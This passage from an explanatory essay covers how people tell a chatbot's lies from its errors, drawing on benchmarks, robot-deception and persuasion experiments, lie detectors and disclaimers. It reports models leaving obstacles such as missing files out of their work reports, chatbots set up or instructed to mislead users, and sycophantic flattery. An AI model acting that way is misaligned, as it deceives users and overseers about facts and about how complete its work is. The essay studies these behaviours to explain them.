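These rates are easy to misread because they leave out the questions a model gets right. The benchmark also gives each model a net score, roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was 54, so it must have been right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, with about 65% right and about 17% wrong. The questions are meant to be hard, so errors are probably rarer in everyday use.

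If a model doesn't have the right answer to conceal, a wrong guess isn't a lie about that fact, though it can still mislead people about the model's knowledge. When a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle, nobody obviously gains, so the user has no good reason to look for a motive. Salem and Sumi point out that a false statement alone doesn't show that a robot lied.

Treating such errors as lies also has a drawback. A user who thinks a chatbot is wrong only when it has something to sell will check its claims about products but believe its claims about historical battles, where it may be guessing just as often.

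Ignorance is a less convincing explanation when a model has already seen the relevant fact. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its alignment tests, these models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

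A user who later discovers the missing file might conclude that the model forgot to mention it. Any report has to leave things out, and the fact that the model's omissions change with its instructions doesn't show that it meant to hide anything. But leaving out an obstacle usually makes the work look more complete than it is. A user who blames every such omission on carelessness will keep overestimating how much work the model has finished, whether or not the model means to mislead.

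### Errors that all favour one side

Suppose a broadband company's chatbot tells a customer that it costs $60 to leave a contract, when leaving is free. On its own, this looks like a mistake. If the chatbot also makes false claims about charges to other customers, and all the claims favour the company, it becomes harder to believe that they are mistakes.

To put rough numbers on this, assume that one company in 100 has set up its chatbot to mislead customers about charges. All of that chatbot's false claims favour the company, while an honest chatbot's errors are independent and favour the company half the time. Each false claim in the company's favour then doubles the odds that the chatbot is misleading customers deliberately:

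odds after n false claims = (1 ÷ 99) × 2ⁿ

| False claims, all in the company's favour | Chance that the deception is deliberate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 91% |

When a company's chatbot makes a false claim to each of ten customers, someone who knows about all ten cases should suspect a lie. But each customer usually sees only one conversation, and is right to suspect an error. If all ten dismiss the claim as a typical chatbot mistake, nobody connects the cases, and the company can make the same excuse each time.

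The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. An outdated price list could cause the chatbot to quote every customer the same wrong fee without anyone intending it. To rule that out, an investigator could first ask a neutral question to check that the chatbot can give the right fee, as the customer-service benchmark did with refunds. If the company learned of the error and left it in place, that would also count against the company.

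Mistaking a lie for an error also makes people worse at judging what the chatbot says next. Suppose it makes 100 statements, 20 false ones about charges and 80 true ones about other things. A customer who thinks it makes random errors might reject a fifth of its statements at random. They would catch four of the false claims but also reject 16 true statements, and be right 68 times out of 100. If they had believed everything, they would have been right 80 times. Their response criterion has moved towards doubt, but their sensitivity (d′) is zero, because they believe the same share of truths and lies. A customer who recognised the company's motive could reject only the claims about charges and be right every time.

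## What helps people catch a machine's lies

A remedy for misplaced trust can help people tell a machine's lies from its truths, or it can just make them doubt everything it says. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot makes 100 true and 100 false statements, and people believe them at the rates given for the machine in the opening example. A general warning makes people doubt all of its statements, while a list of the subjects on which it is unreliable makes them doubt only the false ones.

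| | No remedy | Blunt warning | List of weak subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truths believed (of 100) | 75 | 61 | 75 |
| Lies believed (of 100) | 68 | 53 | 53 |
| Accuracy | 53.5% | 54% | 61% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The warning and the list each help people catch 15 more lies, so an experiment with only false statements would show no difference between them. But the warning also makes people reject 14 more true statements. If 90% of the chatbot's statements were true, the warning would lower accuracy from 71% to 60%, while the list would raise it to 72%.

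### Learning from a robot's feints

People might learn to catch a machine's lies by being fooled a few times. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) tested this with a simulated robot, a disc on a screen that moved towards one of two targets. Each of the 51 participants watched six movements. Halfway through each one, they guessed the target, and then they saw where the robot went.

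For one group, the robot always began with an exaggerated move towards the wrong target. This feint fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer people by the sixth. For another group, the robot stayed between the targets for as long as possible, which fooled about 40% of people at first and about half overall. By the last round, staying between the targets worked significantly better than the feint.

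For the remaining group, the robot feinted in the first round and then mixed feints with honest movements at random. People mostly kept trusting it, so they tended to be right about the honest movements and wrong about the feints. They made more mistakes overall than either other group.

Game theory gives a reason for the robot to feint half the time. If it feints with probability q, someone who always trusts it is right with probability 1 − q, and someone who always distrusts it is right with probability q. Unless q is one half, one of these policies beats guessing.

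The group that faced only feints may not have become any better at reading the robot. They could be right every time by assuming the opposite of what it seemed to be doing. The group that saw both feints and honest movements had to tell them apart, and there is little sign that they could.

Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, ran a longer version with 60 students and 20 rounds. Their simulated robot used feints, zigzags, ambiguous paths and direct movements, and sometimes switched targets at the last moment. Students moved a slider towards the target they expected, and the researchers measured its average distance from the true target. A score of 0 means the slider was at the true target throughout, and guessing would give 0.5.

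For half of the students, the program picked each type of movement at random. For the others, it made a movement less likely to be picked again after the robot used it. The two groups did about equally well for four rounds. After that, students improved against the random robot, while errors against the adaptive one stayed between 0.47 and 0.53. The researchers think the random robot is easier to beat because it sometimes repeats a movement several times in a row, and people recognise it.

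After the 20 rounds, students who had faced the adaptive robot rated their trust in it at 2.2 out of 7 on average, and all of them said its movements were intentional. They distrusted the robot and knew it was trying to deceive them, but still predicted its movements no better than chance.

### Finding out the right answer

In both robot games, people saw the truth after every round, which chatbot users rarely do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much seeing the truth matters. In one of its four experiments, about 200 students answered 30 reasoning questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. The fifth was the correctly answered question that the student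 had been most confident about (95% on average), and the chatbot always argued that the student was wrong.

The table shows the share of students who gave up their correct answer.

| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Among students who received no feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. They had all read a general warning that their adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but it did not lead them to distrust a chatbot that was always wrong.

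Feedback protected students from a chatbot that had already misled them, but it may have left them more vulnerable to a lie from one that had been honest until then. The lamp-like robot posed the same danger when it gave nine good tips before a false one.

Because the last argument was always false, these results can't show whether feedback made students better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Another of the experiments can, because the chatbot's last argument was for the right answer with about half of the 123 students. All of them received feedback, and the last question was one they had been unsure about. Students learned how far to trust the chatbot. It persuaded 95% of them when it had always been right before, compared with 61% when it had always been wrong. But they didn't learn which of its arguments to believe. Across all the groups, the chatbot persuaded 76% of students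 when its last argument was right and 82% when it was wrong, which is not a significant difference.

Participants who had met the consistently wrong chatbot also didn't learn why it was wrong. The researchers had instructed it to mislead them, but participants thought it about equally likely that someone had done so (5.9 out of 7) and that the chatbot had made errors (5.7).

People's prior knowledge helped more. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the chatbot disagreed with someone and its track record gave no clue whether it was right. Among people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, the chatbot was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right, but among those who had been 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right. Almost all of this difference came from people whose original answer was correct.

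The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders and gave everyone feedback. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 78% of people when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.44 and a c of about −0.55. Human persuaders convinced 65% and 33%, which gives a d′ of about 0.83 and a c of about 0.03. People seem to have been more willing to agree with the machine and worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, only the greater willingness to agree was clear.

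The difference in sensitivity could easily be chance, since the advantage of arguing for the right answer did not differ significantly between humans and GPT-5 (p = 0.27). Human persuaders also failed to argue their assigned side in about 9% of conversations, mostly when that side was false, which would have made people look better at resisting human falsehoods than they were.

### Help from a lie detector

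A third party could also judge each statement. Loconte and colleagues tested this with their invented AI lie detector, which gave verdicts on other people's written accounts. They measured the ability to tell honest accounts from deceptive ones with the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen honest account as more truthful than a randomly chosen deceptive one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, and it doesn't depend on the judge's threshold for calling something a lie.

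The formula for a choice between two speakers also converts an AUC to sensitivity, as d′ = √2 × z(AUC).

| Judge | AUC | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate program alone | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| People using the accurate program | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Weak program alone | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| People using the weak program | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Nobody in the experiment judged the accounts without a program, but the usual d′ for people is about 0.2, so the accurate program probably helped a great deal. People would have done better still if they had copied its verdicts. Instead, they moved its verdicts of lying an average of 17 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale, but moved its "truthful" verdicts only about 3 points the other way.

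People's judgments may differ most from the program's confident accusations partly because verdicts at the end of the scale leave more room for disagreement. Even the judgments of someone who ignored the program would differ more from its confident verdicts than from its less confident ones. If that person also had the usual truth bias, the gap would be widest for confident accusations.

People may also hesitate to accuse someone of lying because the accusation can hurt that person. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) had 2,040 people each judge one statement about a stranger's weekend plans. Judges earned 50p for being right. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Without help, only 19% of judges accused the writer of lying.

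Other judges had access to a program that classified 67% of the statements correctly. Some saw its verdict automatically, while others could buy it for 5p. The shares below are calculated from the study's overall accuracy and accusation rates.

| | Liars accused | Honest writers accused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Judges could buy the verdict | 33% | 31% | 51% |
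| Program alone | 81% | 47% | 67% |

When everyone saw the program's verdict, judges accused more than twice as many liars as judges without the program did, but hardly any more honest writers. This is a real improvement in telling the two apart, but it looks bigger than it is because judges without the program did slightly worse than chance, probably through bad luck. When judges had to buy the verdict, accusations rose against both liars and honest writers, and overall accuracy was no better than guessing.

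Only 31% of judges bought the verdict. Those who did followed 85% of verdicts of lying, compared with 40% among judges who were shown a verdict without asking for one. The health assistant's "check" button likewise lowered trust only among people who used it.

Both experiments concern lies told by people. A chatbot has no bonus to lose, so people might accuse it of lying more readily, unless they think the falsehood is a malfunction. A program trained to detect human lies might also fail on a chatbot's, because the verbal signs can differ. Designers could avoid that problem by building signs of lying into the machine, but only if they wanted people to catch its lies. The more general finding, that people fail to use some of a good detector's advice, seems more likely to apply to machines' lies too.

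### Warnings and disclaimers

Chatbots more often come with a general warning than with a verdict on each answer. Blanchard and colleagues found in their review that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they examined. They describe a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice.

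Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger warning in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, trying to lower people's trust in AI before they read misinformation it had generated. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods. Correcting a specific claim afterwards can work, as it did after Costello's misleading chats, but someone first has to know that the claim is false.

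*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) examines labels on chatbots that flatter people and agree with them. Detailed labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much its advice swayed them. One suggested reason is that flattery works by making people feel understood, and a label doesn't change that feeling.

One participant in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) felt more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For AI content, the average rating was 3.11 with a banner at the top of the page and 3.12 with no disclaimer. *The Transparency Trap* suggests that people have learned to ignore banners. But these ratings are a poor measure of what disclaimers do, because people reported nearly the same influence when there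 was no disclaimer to see.

An experiment by Bo and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues also review, comes closer to separating general doubt from the ability to tell good advice from bad. Its 400 participants received a language model's advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on words the model was unsure of, and some received advice that only implied the answer. Each intervention reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but generally didn't make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. The interventions therefore worked more like the blunt warning than the list. In some conditions, people also became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model.

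### Showing people where to look

Like general warnings, lessons about AI could make people harder to convince without making them more discerning. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it because it seemed magical to them, so teaching them how it works might make them less receptive. Orchinik and Rand's warning about motives and Tulin and colleagues' information about generative AI both made people harder to convince.

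More specific information looks more promising. In research by Cabrera and colleagues, described in the review, people read about where an AI system tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, they became better at spotting its errors and judging when to rely on it. Those descriptions are the closest real counterpart to the invented list of weak subjects.

Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it cited sources. An explanation without sources made people rely more on its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. But chatbots can also invent citations, as students who copy references from them have found, so someone still has to look up the source.

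Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones when the model's wording matched its actual confidence.

These more specific remedies work on errors, but most of them could fail against a lie. A chatbot instructed to deceive can sound certain of a false claim and invent a source for it. A broadband company that has set up its chatbot to overstate exit fees is unlikely to list exit fees among the subjects the chatbot gets wrong. Customers would need to learn this from someone else, such as a regulator or a consumer group that had compared many conversations.
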